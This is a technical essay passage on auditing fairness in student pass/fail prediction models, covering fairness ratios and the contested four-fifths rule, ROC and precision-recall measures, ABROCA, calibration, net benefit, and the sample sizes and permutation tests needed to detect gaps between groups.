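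Whether the actual fail rates would also miss the threshold depends on how the analyst treats withdrawals. Suppose 68% of students without a disability pass, which is roughly the OULAD share with withdrawals dropped. A pass ratio of 0.77 then means that 52% of disabled students pass, and the fail rates of 32% and 48% have a ratio of 0.67, which also misses the threshold. If withdrawals count as fails and only 47% of students without a disability pass, the same pass ratio means that 36% of disabled students pass. The fail rates are then 53% and 64%, and their ratio of 0.83 meets the threshold even though the pass ratio does not.

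Riazy and colleagues recommend using normalised mutual information as well. It measures how much the prediction reveals about a student's group, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and swapping the labels doesn't change it. The original classifier's value for the invented cohort is about 0.008, which is hard to interpret because it looks negligible beside a fail ratio of 0.72. The difference in predicted rates also keeps its size after a swap and is much easier to explain, so it seems better to report that alongside a ratio.

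### Lowering the pass mark moves the ratios apart

Ratios can also conflict when they are used to measure change over time. Suppose two groups, A and B, have normally distributed marks with the same spread, and B's average is half a standard deviation below A's. The table shows how the ratios change as a school lowers the pass mark while the students' marks stay the same.

| Pass mark, relative to A's mean | A passes | B passes | B's pass rate divided by A's | B's fail rate divided by A's | Difference in points |
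|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the mean | 50.0% | 30.9% | 0.62 | 1.38 | 19.1 |
| 1 standard deviation below | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.82 | 1.94 | 15.0 |
| 1.5 standard deviations below | 93.3% | 84.1% | 0.90 | 2.37 | 9.2 |
| 2 standard deviations below | 97.7% | 93.3% | 0.95 | 2.94 | 4.4 |

As the pass mark falls, B's pass rate gets closer to A's in relative terms, but its fail rate gets further away. Someone comparing pass rates would report that the school had become more equal, and someone comparing fail rates would report the opposite. The difference in percentage points shrinks, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because the difference would also be small at a very high pass mark, where few students in either group pass.

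The same calculation applies to predicted passes when a college lowers a classifier's threshold. It helps explain why a fairness ratio from a college where 95% of students pass is hard to compare with one from a college where 60% do. If the marks are normally distributed, an auditor can remove the effect of the cutoff by converting each pass rate into a number of standard deviations. The groups are then 0.5 standard deviations apart in every row of the table.

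Real distributions may not follow this pattern exactly. In the earlier three-score example, lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5 raises the ratio of predicted passes from 0.50 to 0.79, while B's predicted fail rate stays at 2.17 times A's. An auditor therefore needs the actual rates before and after a change. When Le Quy and colleagues moved the pass mark in real school data, the fairness measures also moved in different directions.

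### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". The rule concerns employment decisions such as hiring or promotion, where it is clearer which outcome to count. Someone who applies the rule to an early warning system has to decide whether "selected" means that a student is predicted to pass or is on the list for help.

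Missing the threshold has never been enough to prove illegal discrimination. Fairlearn's guide describes it as one of several statistics that can establish an initial case, after which a court considers the cause of the gap and the details of the job. The guide says the rule has no validity outside US federal employment law and calls its use elsewhere a "portability trap". That criticism seems right for pass/fail predictions. A ratio can still be a useful description, but the law gives no reason to consider 0.79 unfair to students and 0.81 fair.

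The rule's standing in employment law is now uncertain too. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel addressed Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, in an opinion dated 9 June 2026, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The opinion concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race. Under the opinion, statistics could still be used as evidence of intentional discrimination, but a claimant would have to show that a specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it.

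The opinion did not itself repeal the Guidelines or end this kind of liability. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that the opinion lacks the force of law and that they can still face claims over unequal effects. But federal agencies have begun to act on it. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, OPM, the government's personnel office, issued an interim rule that removes references to the Guidelines from its federal hiring regulations and took effect on 31 July.

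The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, with an effective date in January 2027, but that there was no final rule at the time of its article. It also quoted the EEOC as saying the change would not affect how other agencies interpret the Guidelines. According to the EEOC's 2026 regulatory plan, its power to make legislative rules under Title VII covers only procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The four-fifths threshold has therefore served as enforcement guidance, not as a binding test from Congress.

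Title VI is the more relevant US law for a college's predictions about its students. It prohibits discrimination on the basis of race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Office of Legal Counsel points out that Congress added liability for unequal effects to Title VII in 1991 but never added it to Title VI. It also cites a Justice Department rule of December 2025 that removed parts of the department's Title VI regulations and interprets the statute as covering only intentional discrimination. A college that cites the four-fifths rule in a student audit is therefore using a disputed threshold from a different area of law.

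### Does the prediction bring help or exclusion?

Hardt and colleagues use the "advantaged" outcome as the positive class. This works well for lending, because people who will repay stand to lose most if the bank predicts that they won't. In an early warning system, passing is the better outcome, but students get help when they are predicted to fail. Students who will fail therefore stand to lose most from a wrong prediction, so fail is usually the better positive class.

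Fairlearn's guide recommends equal opportunity when extra false positives are much less likely to cause harm than missed true positives. If a flag brings an offer of advice, missing a student who needs it is usually worse than offering it to one who doesn't, which supports making fail the positive class. If the college uses the prediction to deny students a place on an advanced course, wrongly excluding a student who would pass may be worse than admitting one who will fail, which would support making pass the positive class.

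| What a prediction of "fail" brings | A student who will pass is predicted to fail | A student who will fail is predicted to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Help, such as a meeting with an adviser | Gets unnecessary help, may feel singled out and may take up another student's slot | Misses help that might have prevented the failure |
| Exclusion, such as losing a place on a course | Loses an opportunity they would have used successfully | Keeps the place but may lose time and money on a course they fail |

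The same predictions can disadvantage either group, depending on how the college uses a flag. The earlier classifier with three scores had higher pass recall in A and higher fail recall in B. If the college helps flagged students, A is disadvantaged because its failing students are less likely to be flagged. If the college excludes flagged students, B is disadvantaged because its passing students are more likely to be wrongly excluded.

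Support can turn into exclusion if it replaces the course the student wanted. Riazy and colleagues note that students whom a model predicts to do badly may get help, but a college may also move them to a lower-level learning environment that takes away their chance to do well. However, a student left in a course that is too hard may also suffer if nothing is adjusted.

A college can also collect predictions for one purpose and later use them for another. If the use is mixed or likely to change, an audit should report recall for both pass and fail in each group. Equalised odds includes both recalls, but a single score does not identify which group is at a disadvantage. In the three-score example, the recall gaps add up to about 0.49, but that total does not show that the gaps favour different groups.

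### How one early warning study chose

Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025), in *Balancing Act*, treated being at risk as the positive class. They studied 215 students at seven Indiana high schools who were taking Advanced Placement Statistics, a college-level course with a final exam scored from 1 to 5. Students counted as at risk if they scored below 3, because colleges typically require at least a 3 for credit. Cheng and colleagues argue that early warning systems should focus on reducing missed cases, since students who don't get timely help may lose later academic opportunities.

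Cheng and colleagues also warn that repeatedly giving one group unnecessary learning materials could reinforce existing differences, and that flagging a group disproportionately could subject it to excessive surveillance. Their audit uses four measures, each with a limit of 0.20. Making pass the positive class would not change the difference in predicted rates or the average of the two recall gaps, but it could change the equal opportunity and predictive parity gaps.

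Cheng and colleagues' choice of positive class makes the models' main weakness easy to see. The table gives the average results of four models after the first review assignment, before the researchers rebalanced the data. The figures for students who were not at risk are calculated from the published averages and are approximate, as are both F1 scores.

| | At risk as positive | Not at risk as positive |
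|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Precision | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 0.38 | 0.76 |

The models missed about two-thirds of the at-risk students, though a school that saw only the second column might think they were reasonably good. Their average accuracy was 0.653. The published averages imply that about a third of the students were at risk, so predicting that nobody was at risk would have had an accuracy of about 0.67. The models' average recall was also slightly lower than the 0.375 they achieved from background information alone.

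Cheng and colleagues nevertheless suggest that this was the best stage for identifying at-risk students, partly because the average gaps between racial groups were below 0.20 on all four measures. That limit is too generous for such an uncommon prediction. The published averages imply that the models flagged about 23% of students. A model could flag 25% of one group and 6% of another and still meet the limit on the gap in predicted rates, although students in the first group would be about four times as likely to be flagged.

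## What do ranking and probability measures add?

Recall, precision and the predicted pass rate all depend on where a college sets its threshold. An auditor who has the scores can also examine how well they rank students and whether they are accurate as probabilities.

### From scores to a ROC curve

The earlier model with three scores (0.9, 0.6 and 0.2) shows how a ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve works. The threshold starts so high that the model predicts nobody will pass, then falls one score at a time. The curve records the pass recall and the false pass rate at each step. The false pass rate is the share of failing students predicted to pass.

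| Predicted to pass | A: false pass rate | A: pass recall | B: false pass rate | B: pass recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Score of 0.6 or more | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots pass recall against the false pass rate as the pass threshold varies. Scores unrelated to the outcome would give a diagonal line, and a perfect ranking would give a curve that goes straight up to the top left corner. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random passing student has a higher score than a random failing student, with ties counting as half. It is 0.804 in group A and 0.819 in group B.

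Each axis of the ROC curve is a share of the students with one true outcome, so changing the class ratio alone does not affect either axis. If group B had twice as many failing students, with the same distribution of scores, its pass odds would fall from 1.35 to 0.68, but the curve and the AUROC would not change. In real groups, the distribution of scores often differs along with the class ratio, for the same reason that recall can vary with the base rate.

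*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) calls AUROC sensitive to the class ratio, though others describe it as independent. The paper gives less weight to imbalanced subgroups when searching for people whom a model serves badly. The concern makes sense when searching many subgroups, because an AUROC based on a handful of failing students can be extreme by chance. The paper's significance test handles this by comparing each subgroup with random sets of people of the same size and class balance.

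### The precision-recall curve has a moving baseline

A precision-recall curve uses the same thresholds but plots precision against recall. If scores are unrelated to the outcome, students above any threshold pass, on average, at the same rate as everyone else, so precision equals the base rate of the positive class at every level of recall. In the cohort, this chance level is 0.68 for pass and 0.32 for fail. For pass, it is 0.75 in group A and 0.575 in group B.

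The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) depends on the base rate. *Average precision*, the usual estimate of this area, multiplies each increase in recall by the precision at that threshold and adds up the products. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compares two sets of cases with the same ROC curve. Average precision is 0.918 when half the cases are positive and 0.463 when 5% are.

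The same thing happens between groups. The original invented classifier has a pass recall of 0.90 and a fail recall of 0.60 in both groups. If we treat it as a model with only two scores, its average precision for pass in group A is 0.9 × 0.871 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.859.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Average precision for pass | 0.859 | 0.735 |
| Average precision for pass, divided by chance level | 1.15 | 1.28 |
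| Average precision for fail | 0.500 | 0.660 |
| Average precision for fail, divided by chance level | 2.00 | 1.55 |

Average precision is lower for B if pass is the positive class and lower for A if fail is. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) divides average precision by the base rate to show how far a model improves on chance. That use is reasonable, but the ratio does not make groups comparable, and here it reverses both comparisons.

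Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a toolbox for comparing a model's performance between groups, also warn against comparing AUPRC across different base rates. They offer an alternative from Flach and colleagues, which replaces precision with

precision gain = (precision − base rate) / [(1 − base rate) × precision]

and converts recall in the same way. With pass as positive, precision gain simplifies to 1 − (false pass rate / pass recall), so the base rate disappears. It does not disappear from recall gain. For the invented classifier, precision gain is 0.56 in both groups, yet the area under the new curve is 0.46 in A and 0.51 in B if tied students are placed in random order. The correction removes only part of the problem.

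### Should AUPRC replace AUROC when one class is rare?

Many guides recommend AUPRC for imbalanced data. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, that a large number of false positives can still be a small share of a very large class. Suppose 100 of 10,000 students fail and a model wrongly flags 5% of those who pass. That makes 495 false positives, so even if the model finds every failing student, only 17% of its flags are correct. An adviser would notice this at once, but a 5% false positive rate looks small on a ROC curve.

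This is a good reason to report precision. It does not settle which area to use when choosing between models, since all of them face the same base rate on the same data. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make that argument in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They start by writing both areas in terms of the same errors. Take fail as the positive class and rank students by their risk of failing. For each failing student, let W be the share of passing students ranked higher, and L the share of all students ranked higher. Then

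AUROC = 1 − average of W

AUPRC = 1 − (share of students who pass) × average of W/L

with both averages taken over the failing students. Dividing by L gives more weight to errors near the top of the list, where L is small.

McDermott and colleagues define a ranking mistake as two adjacent cases ranked in the wrong order. Suppose six students, ranked from highest risk to lowest, turn out to pass, fail, fail, pass, fail and pass. Swapping the first two students corrects one mistake, and swapping the fourth and fifth corrects another. Either swap alone raises AUROC from 5/9 to 6/9, but the first raises average precision from 0.589 to 0.756 and the second only to 0.639.

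According to their second theorem, AUPRC always gains more from correcting the higher mistake. This is slightly too strong for ordinary average precision. The gain from moving a failing student up from position k + 1 to k is proportional to the precision at position k + 1, divided by k, so a lower correction can add more if precision improves further down the list. For example, in a list of four passes, two fails, a pass and a fail, the lower correction adds 0.018 and the higher one 0.017. The theorem holds whenever precision is no better at the lower mistake, as in most useful rankings.

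Their third theorem concerns models that are calibrated in a group where positives are very rare. Few of that group's members can have high scores. With a base rate of 5%, at most 10% can score 0.5 or more. As the group's base rate approaches zero, the correction that would raise AUPRC most will almost certainly involve two people from the other group. Choosing models by AUPRC can then favour the group with more positives. In the invented cohort, that would be B if fail is positive and A if pass is positive, although the fail rates of 25% in A and 42.5% in B are far from the near-zero base rate in the theorem.

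McDermott and colleagues tested the effect on simulated groups with 5% and 1% positives and an initial AUROC of about 0.85. They improved the ranking in small steps, either by correcting one mistake at a time or by shuffling nearby scores and keeping the best result. When they selected changes by AUROC, both groups improved at about the same pace. Selecting by AUPRC mainly improved the group with more positives, and in the shuffling test AUROC fell in the other group. But each group had only 200 members in the first test and 100 in the second, so the 1% group had about two positives in the first and one in the second.

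They also trained models on four real datasets and compared groups by sex and race in each. They tested whether models with a high overall AUPRC tended to have a larger AUROC gap in favour of the group with more positives, and whether this tendency was stronger than for models with a high overall AUROC. Results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. The difference in this tendency between the two measures grew as the base rates moved apart (rank correlation 0.905, p = 0.002). That p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the eight comparisons come from only four datasets.

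One of these was the law school data, with passing the bar exam as the positive class. The pass rates were 96.5% for white applicants and 77.2% for black applicants, a ratio of only 1.25. With failing as the positive class, the rates would have been 3.5% and 22.8%, a ratio of 6.5, more extreme than in the simulation. That choice would have made the data a much better test for early warning systems, where fail is usually the class of interest.

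The advice to prefer AUPRC is widespread but often poorly supported. Using language models and a manual check, McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make it. The advice still appears, as in *VAE-Inf* (2026), which says that the more common class may dominate AUROC. But adding more cases of that class with the same score distribution would leave AUROC unchanged.

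McDermott and colleagues do see a use for AUPRC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing molecules for laboratory tests. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUROC, because a low false positive rate can hide many false detections, and AUPRC, because it does not keep the share of false detections below a chosen limit.

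McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for sharing scarce help between groups. That seems only partly right for an early warning system, because AUROC weights the order of students advisers will never contact as heavily as the order of those near the top of the list. An audit can avoid this problem by reporting fail precision and fail recall in each group at the list length the college can support.

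### When two ROC curves cross

Two groups can have almost the same AUROC but differently shaped ROC curves. ABROCA (Absolute Between-ROC Area) measures the area between the curves:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t)| dt

Here ROC_A(t) is the pass recall in group A when its false pass rate is t, and ROC_B(t) is the same for group B. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2025) explains why the absolute value is used. If the curves cross, an advantage for one group at some thresholds offsets an advantage for the other group at other thresholds, so the difference in AUROC can be close to zero.

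The curves of the three-score model cross at a false pass rate of about 0.24. B's curve is higher to the left of that point, where the area between the curves is 0.036, and A's is higher to the right, where the area is 0.021. The difference in AUROC is the difference between these areas, 0.015, while ABROCA is their sum, 0.057. ABROCA is never smaller than the difference in AUROC, and chance can inflate it, especially in small samples. It also does not show which group has the better ranking.

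ABROCA can reveal differences between groups even when a classifier gives almost everyone the same decision. In Le Quy and colleagues' law school results, the support vector machine predicted a pass for nearly everyone, so its recall gaps were tiny, but its ABROCA of 0.0833 was the largest of the six models.

| Law school model | Balanced accuracy | Sum of the two recall gaps | ABROCA |
|---|---|---|---|
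| Naive Bayes | 0.778 | 0.811 | 0.032 |
| Decision tree | 0.630 | 0.325 | 0.034 |
| Support vector machine | 0.503 | 0.017 | 0.083 |
| AdaFair | 0.500 | 0 | 0.082 |

The support vector machine's scores separated passing from failing students differently in the two racial groups, but its threshold was too low for this to affect many decisions. If a law school raised the threshold to get a usable list of at-risk students, the difference could appear in the recalls.

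Naive Bayes shows the opposite pattern, with the largest recall gaps and the smallest ABROCA. ABROCA compares the groups at equal false pass rates, but a college normally applies one threshold to everyone, and that threshold can fall at very different points on two similar ROC curves. Sutariya and Petersen found that a chest X-ray model's AUROC did not differ significantly between racial groups, but the share of ill patients it wrongly classified as healthy did. Even when ABROCA is small, auditors therefore still need to check both recalls at the threshold in use.

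### Ranking students from different groups

Each group's AUROC compares passing and failing students only within that group. A college that ranks all its students in one list also compares members of A with members of B. For the three-score model, there are four kinds of pairs.

| Passing student | Failing student | Probability that the passing student scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Group A | 0.804 |
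| Group B | Group B | 0.819 |
| Group A | Group B | 0.909 |
| Group B | Group A | 0.702 |

The first two probabilities are the ordinary AUROCs, and they look similar. The last two show that ranking errors between groups mostly go one way. A failing student in A is much more likely to look safer than a passing student in B than a failing student in B is to look safer than a passing student in A. Failing students in A are therefore more likely to lose an advising slot to someone in the other group who didn't need it. Kallus and Zhou call these cross-group probabilities xAUC. Borkan and colleagues (2019) proposed similar measures for software that detects abusive comments.

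Within-group measures can miss how a model ranks students in one group against students in the other. In an extreme case, a model gives every student in A a score of 0.75 and every student in B a score of 0.575, which are the groups' base rates. AUROC is 0.5 in both groups and ABROCA is zero, but every passing student in B ranks below every failing student in A. The AUROC for the whole cohort is 0.60, and it exceeds 0.5 only because the two groups have different scores.

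However, a cross-group gap does not prove that the scores are wrong. The three-score model is calibrated in both groups, and the gap arises because more of A's students have high scores.

### Are the probabilities right for each group?

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* illustrates this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would appear not to need advanced surgery. The unaltered model had a good AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied.

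Calibration measures how well predicted probabilities match actual pass rates. The simplest check compares a group's average score with its base rate. A stricter check uses a calibration plot, which shows the share of students who pass at each score. An audit needs a plot for each group, because errors in different groups can cancel out when the groups are combined. For example, a score of 0.68 for every student would be calibrated overall but too low for group A and too high for group B.

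Each plot can be reduced to one number, such as the expected calibration error. To calculate it, auditors divide people into bins by score and average the absolute differences between predicted and actual rates. Sutariya and Petersen warn that this error depends strongly on sample size, so two groups of different sizes can get different values even if the model is equally well calibrated for both.

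The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the mean squared error used in the unfairness budget, so lower is better. But it also depends on the base rate. A model that gives everyone the base rate p as a score has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and only 0.0099 when p is 0.01. (The medical guidance misprints the second figure as 0.09.) A low Brier score for a rare outcome may therefore be little evidence that a model predicts well.

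The three-score model has a worse Brier score in B (0.162) than in A (0.123), mostly because B's outcomes are harder to predict from the base rate alone. The scaled Brier score, which is one minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to that of the constant prediction, is 0.34 in both groups.

The measure that Atif and Giudici (2026) propose in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* seems open to the same objection. It compares groups by the distance between each person's outcome and predicted probability. In the three-score model, the average distance is 0.25 in A and 0.32 in B, even though the probabilities are right for both groups. Atif and Giudici rejected the hypothesis of equal errors for all four models they fitted to mortgage data, but that result alone does not show that any model was miscalibrated for one group.

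### Do the scores lead to better decisions?

Giving everyone their group's base rate is perfectly calibrated by group, but it gives advisers no help in choosing between two students in the same group. To judge whether predictions are useful, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* recommends net benefit, which takes the costs of errors into account. For an early warning system, it is

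net benefit = (correct flags − w × needless flags) / number of students

where w is the cost of a needless flag relative to the benefit of a correct one. Under the college's earlier three-to-one weighting, w is 1/3 and the threshold for a flag is a 25% risk of failing. A model is worth using only if it does better than flagging everyone and flagging no one.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Whole cohort |
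|---|---|---|---|
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everyone | 0 | 0.233 | 0.093 |
| Use only the group's base rate | 0 | 0.233 | 0.093 |
| Use the three-score model | 0.140 | 0.303 | 0.205 |

The group base rates are perfectly calibrated but add nothing. The three-score model helps in both groups. Its net benefit is higher in B, but it improves on the best simple policy by only 0.07 there, compared with 0.14 in A. An auditor who looked only at raw net benefit would wrongly conclude that B gains more from the model.

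The medical guidance reviewed 32 performance measures and recommends that every evaluation include AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome. It advises against AUPRC and F1 for medical decisions and argues that class imbalance has received too much attention, because an outcome's rarity does not determine how harmful it is to miss. Newer advice is divided, and *Model validation in machine learning* still accepts average precision, provided that authors report the base rate beside it.

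The four recommended items suit a fairness audit if the auditor produces them for each group and adds cross-group comparisons. Net benefit still assumes that the college can act on every flag. In the cohort, the 25% risk threshold flags 440 students, but a college with 220 advising slots could contact only those with the lowest score, 0.2. It would then reach 61% of group B's failing students but only 48% of group A's.

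## How many failing students does an audit need?

An audit tests a classifier on one set of students, and another set from the same college would give slightly different results. This sampling error depends on how many students are in a measure's denominator. The denominator of fail recall includes only the failing students, who may be a small part of the group.

Take a group of 100 students, of whom 68 pass and 32 fail. If a recall of R rests on n students, its 95% margin of error is approximately

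margin = 1.96 × √[R(1 − R)/n]

A fail recall of 0.60 calculated from 32 students has a margin of error of 0.17, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 0.43 and 0.77. A pass recall of 0.90 calculated from 68 students has a margin of error of 0.07. The margin for fail recall is wider partly because there are fewer failing students, and partly because proportions near 0.5 vary more between samples than proportions near 0 or 1.

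A gap between two groups is less certain than either recall, because both contribute sampling error:

margin of a gap = 1.96 × √[R_A(1 − R_A)/n_A + R_B(1 − R_B)/n_B]

In the invented cohort, the classifier has the same pass recall and the same fail recall in both groups, so both gaps are zero. The margin of error is 0.05 for the gap in pass recall but 0.11 for the gap in fail recall. Even with 1,000 students, an auditor could not rule out a ten-point difference in the share of failing students the classifier finds. Group A contributes more to this uncertainty than group B because it has 20 fewer failing students, despite having 200 more students overall.

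Many colleges would have fewer cases than this, because they use most of their data to train the classifier. If this college kept 30% of the cohort for testing, the test set would contain about 45 failing students from A and 51 from B, and the margin would rise to 0.20.

### Detecting a ten-point gap

Suppose the true fail recall is 0.60 in one group and 0.50 in the other. Auditors usually call a gap statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also want a good chance, typically 80%, of getting a significant result when the gap is real. This chance is the test's power. For 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the cutoff, or 2.80 in total. With n failing students in each group, this gives

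n = 2.80² × [R_A(1 − R_A) + R_B(1 − R_B)]/gap²

For recalls of 0.60 and 0.50, an audit needs 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25)/0.01, or about 385, failing students per group. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different formula, which gives 387.

| True fail recalls | Failing students per group | Students per group if 32% fail | Students per group if 10% fail |
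|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 95 | 300 | 950 |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 385 | 1,200 | 3,850 |
| 0.60 and 0.55 | 1,531 | 4,800 | 15,300 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of students needed to detect it. A ten-point gap in pass recall is much easier to detect than the same gap in fail recall. For pass recalls of 0.90 and 0.80, an auditor needs 197 passing students per group, or about 290 students per group if 68% pass. An audit may therefore have enough students to compare how often the classifier wrongly flags passing students in each group, but far too few to compare how often it misses failing students.

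If the groups have different base rates, the auditor needs a different number of students from each. At the cohort's fail rates of 25% for A and 42.5% for B, the auditor would need about 1,540 students from A and 900 from B to have 385 failing students in each group.

Adding students from the larger group cannot fully make up for having too few failing students in the smaller one. Even if the auditor knew that the larger group's fail recall was exactly 0.60, a smaller group with a recall of 0.50 would need 197 failing students for 80% power. With 100, the power could never exceed about 52%.

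An audit of the cohort itself, with 150 failing students in one group and 170 in the other, would have only 44% power to detect a true gap of 0.10. The observed gap would have to be at least 0.109 to be significant, so any significant result would overstate the true gap.

In a study this small, a non-significant gap is weak evidence of equal treatment. If the true recall is 0.60 in both groups, an auditor would need about 410 failing students per group to have 80% power to rule out a gap of 0.10 in either direction.

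Ivrissimtzis and colleagues propose using the sample size needed to detect a gap as a measure of bias, with a smaller number meaning more bias. They apply it to published face recognition results, in which one algorithm correctly recognised 65.0% of Asian women and 79.8% of Asian men, and another recognised 81.6% and 94.4%. The second has the smaller gap (12.9 points against 14.8) but counts as more biased on this measure, because 101 cases would be enough to detect its gap, compared with 154 for the first. The measure seems more useful for planning an audit than for judging harm, since the first algorithm's gap affects more people.

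### Gaps that appear by chance

Auditors often report the size of a gap without its direction, so sampling error nearly always produces a gap above zero, even when the groups' true recalls are equal. If two groups of 100 students each include 32 who fail, and the true fail recall is 0.60 in both, the observed recalls will differ by about 0.10 on average. With five such groups, the largest gap between any two will average about 0.20, the limit Cheng and colleagues set for an acceptable gap in their early warning study.

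ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, has the same problem because it is never negative. Borchers and Baker measured the effect by simulating two groups with identical true ROC curves and an AUROC of 0.8. They drew scores from bell-shaped distributions, trained a logistic regression on 80% of the cases and calculated ABROCA on the remaining 20%. They repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size, keeping the two groups equal in size and the two classes equal in size.

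| Cases in the test set | Median ABROCA with no true difference |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

With 100 test cases, the middle 95% of results started at 0.03, so an auditor would almost always see a gap of at least that size. The three-score model's ABROCA of 0.057 would be unremarkable in a test set of 100 cases but above the median in a test set of 500.

The distribution is also skewed, with a long tail of high values. Borchers and Baker found more skew when 90% of cases were in one class or one group, and the most when both classes and groups were imbalanced. They therefore warn that studies may have reported bias where there was only noise.

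In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers (2025) proposes a randomisation test. The auditor shuffles the group labels many times and recalculates ABROCA each time. The p-value is the share of shuffled values that exceed the value for the original labels. No standard distribution fitted the simulated values well, so Borchers advises against parametric tests such as the t-test.

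The test needs a lot of data. With 1,000 balanced test cases, it reached 80% power only if the groups' AUROCs differed by at least 0.1. To detect a difference of 0.05 with the same power, it often needed well over 2,000 cases. When 90% of cases were in one class or one group, power to detect a difference of 0.1 stayed low even with 2,000 cases. If a college tests on 20% of its data, it needs 5,000 students to get 1,000 test cases.

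Both papers cover only 50 to 50 and 90 to 10 splits, so neither gives a figure for 68 to 32. A rough estimate can be based on the sampling variance of AUROC, which for the bell-shaped score distributions used in the simulations is roughly proportional to 1/[np(1 − p)], where n is the number of cases and p is the pass share. By this estimate, 1,000 cases at 68 to 32 give the same precision as about 870 balanced cases, while 1,000 cases at 90 to 10 give the same precision as only 360. The power at 68 to 32 should therefore be much closer to the balanced result than to the 90 to 10 result, although ABROCA may not follow the formula exactly.

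### ABROCA in real data with 70% passes

In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) got a split close to 68 to 32 from Open University data (OULAD). They studied knowledge tracing, which predicts how well a student will do on the next piece of work based on their earlier work. About 96% of assessment submissions reached the official pass mark of 40, so the researchers counted only marks of 70 or more as successes, which gave a success rate of 70%. The test set had about 29,000 submissions from 3,965 students.

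Four models had ABROCA values of 0.015 to 0.019 between women and men, with p-values of 0.025 or less. The values were 0.004 to 0.005 between students from more deprived areas and those from areas of middling deprivation, with p-values of 0.75 or more. The agreement among the four models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all four used data from the same students and so share sampling error.

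For deprivation, one model had an ABROCA of 0.004, which fell outside its 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.016. Dang and colleagues bootstrapped the interval by repeatedly drawing samples of students from the test set, with replacement, and recalculating ABROCA for each sample. This resampling adds to the noise already in the data, and noise increases the area that ABROCA measures. A bootstrap interval for ABROCA that excludes zero is therefore not evidence of bias. Dang and colleagues instead test significance by shuffling labels.

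Their results also depended on the pass mark. With a mark of 60, none of the gaps between the sexes was significant. With a mark of 40, ABROCA rose to between 0.032 and 0.039 for both sex and deprivation, and all of these gaps were significant, with p-values as high as 0.045. Only about 1,100 submissions in the test set fell below 40, so chance alone would tend to produce larger ABROCA values there. The shuffling allows for this, but a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence in an audit with many tests. The main audit had 44 tests, of which about two would be significant by chance alone. After correction for the number of tests, the difference between the sexes at a mark of 70 remained significant for three of the four models.

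### When shuffled labels give the wrong answer

Borchers's test and the one in Dang and colleagues' audit both shuffle labels among all students. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can mislead when the groups have different base rates. Shuffling makes the groups alike in every respect, including their pass rates, so the shuffled gaps may vary much more or much less than a gap between the real groups would.

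Suppose 100 students fail in a group of 1,000, 4,500 fail in another group of 9,000, and the true fail recall is 0.60 in both. The observed gap in recall has a standard error of 0.050, mostly because the smaller group has only 100 failing students. Shuffling the group labels across all students gives that group about 460 failing students, so the standard error of the shuffled gaps is only 0.024. A test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 34% of the time. If the smaller group instead had the higher fail rate, the test could be far too cautious.

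DiCiccio and colleagues describe two remedies. The first is to shuffle passing and failing students separately, which keeps the number of fails in each group fixed. This still assumes that students with the same outcome have the same characteristics in both groups. The second is to divide each gap by its own estimated standard error before comparing it with the shuffled gaps. That works for AUROC in large samples, but ABROCA's distribution is harder to describe, so shuffling within each outcome seems more practical for ABROCA.

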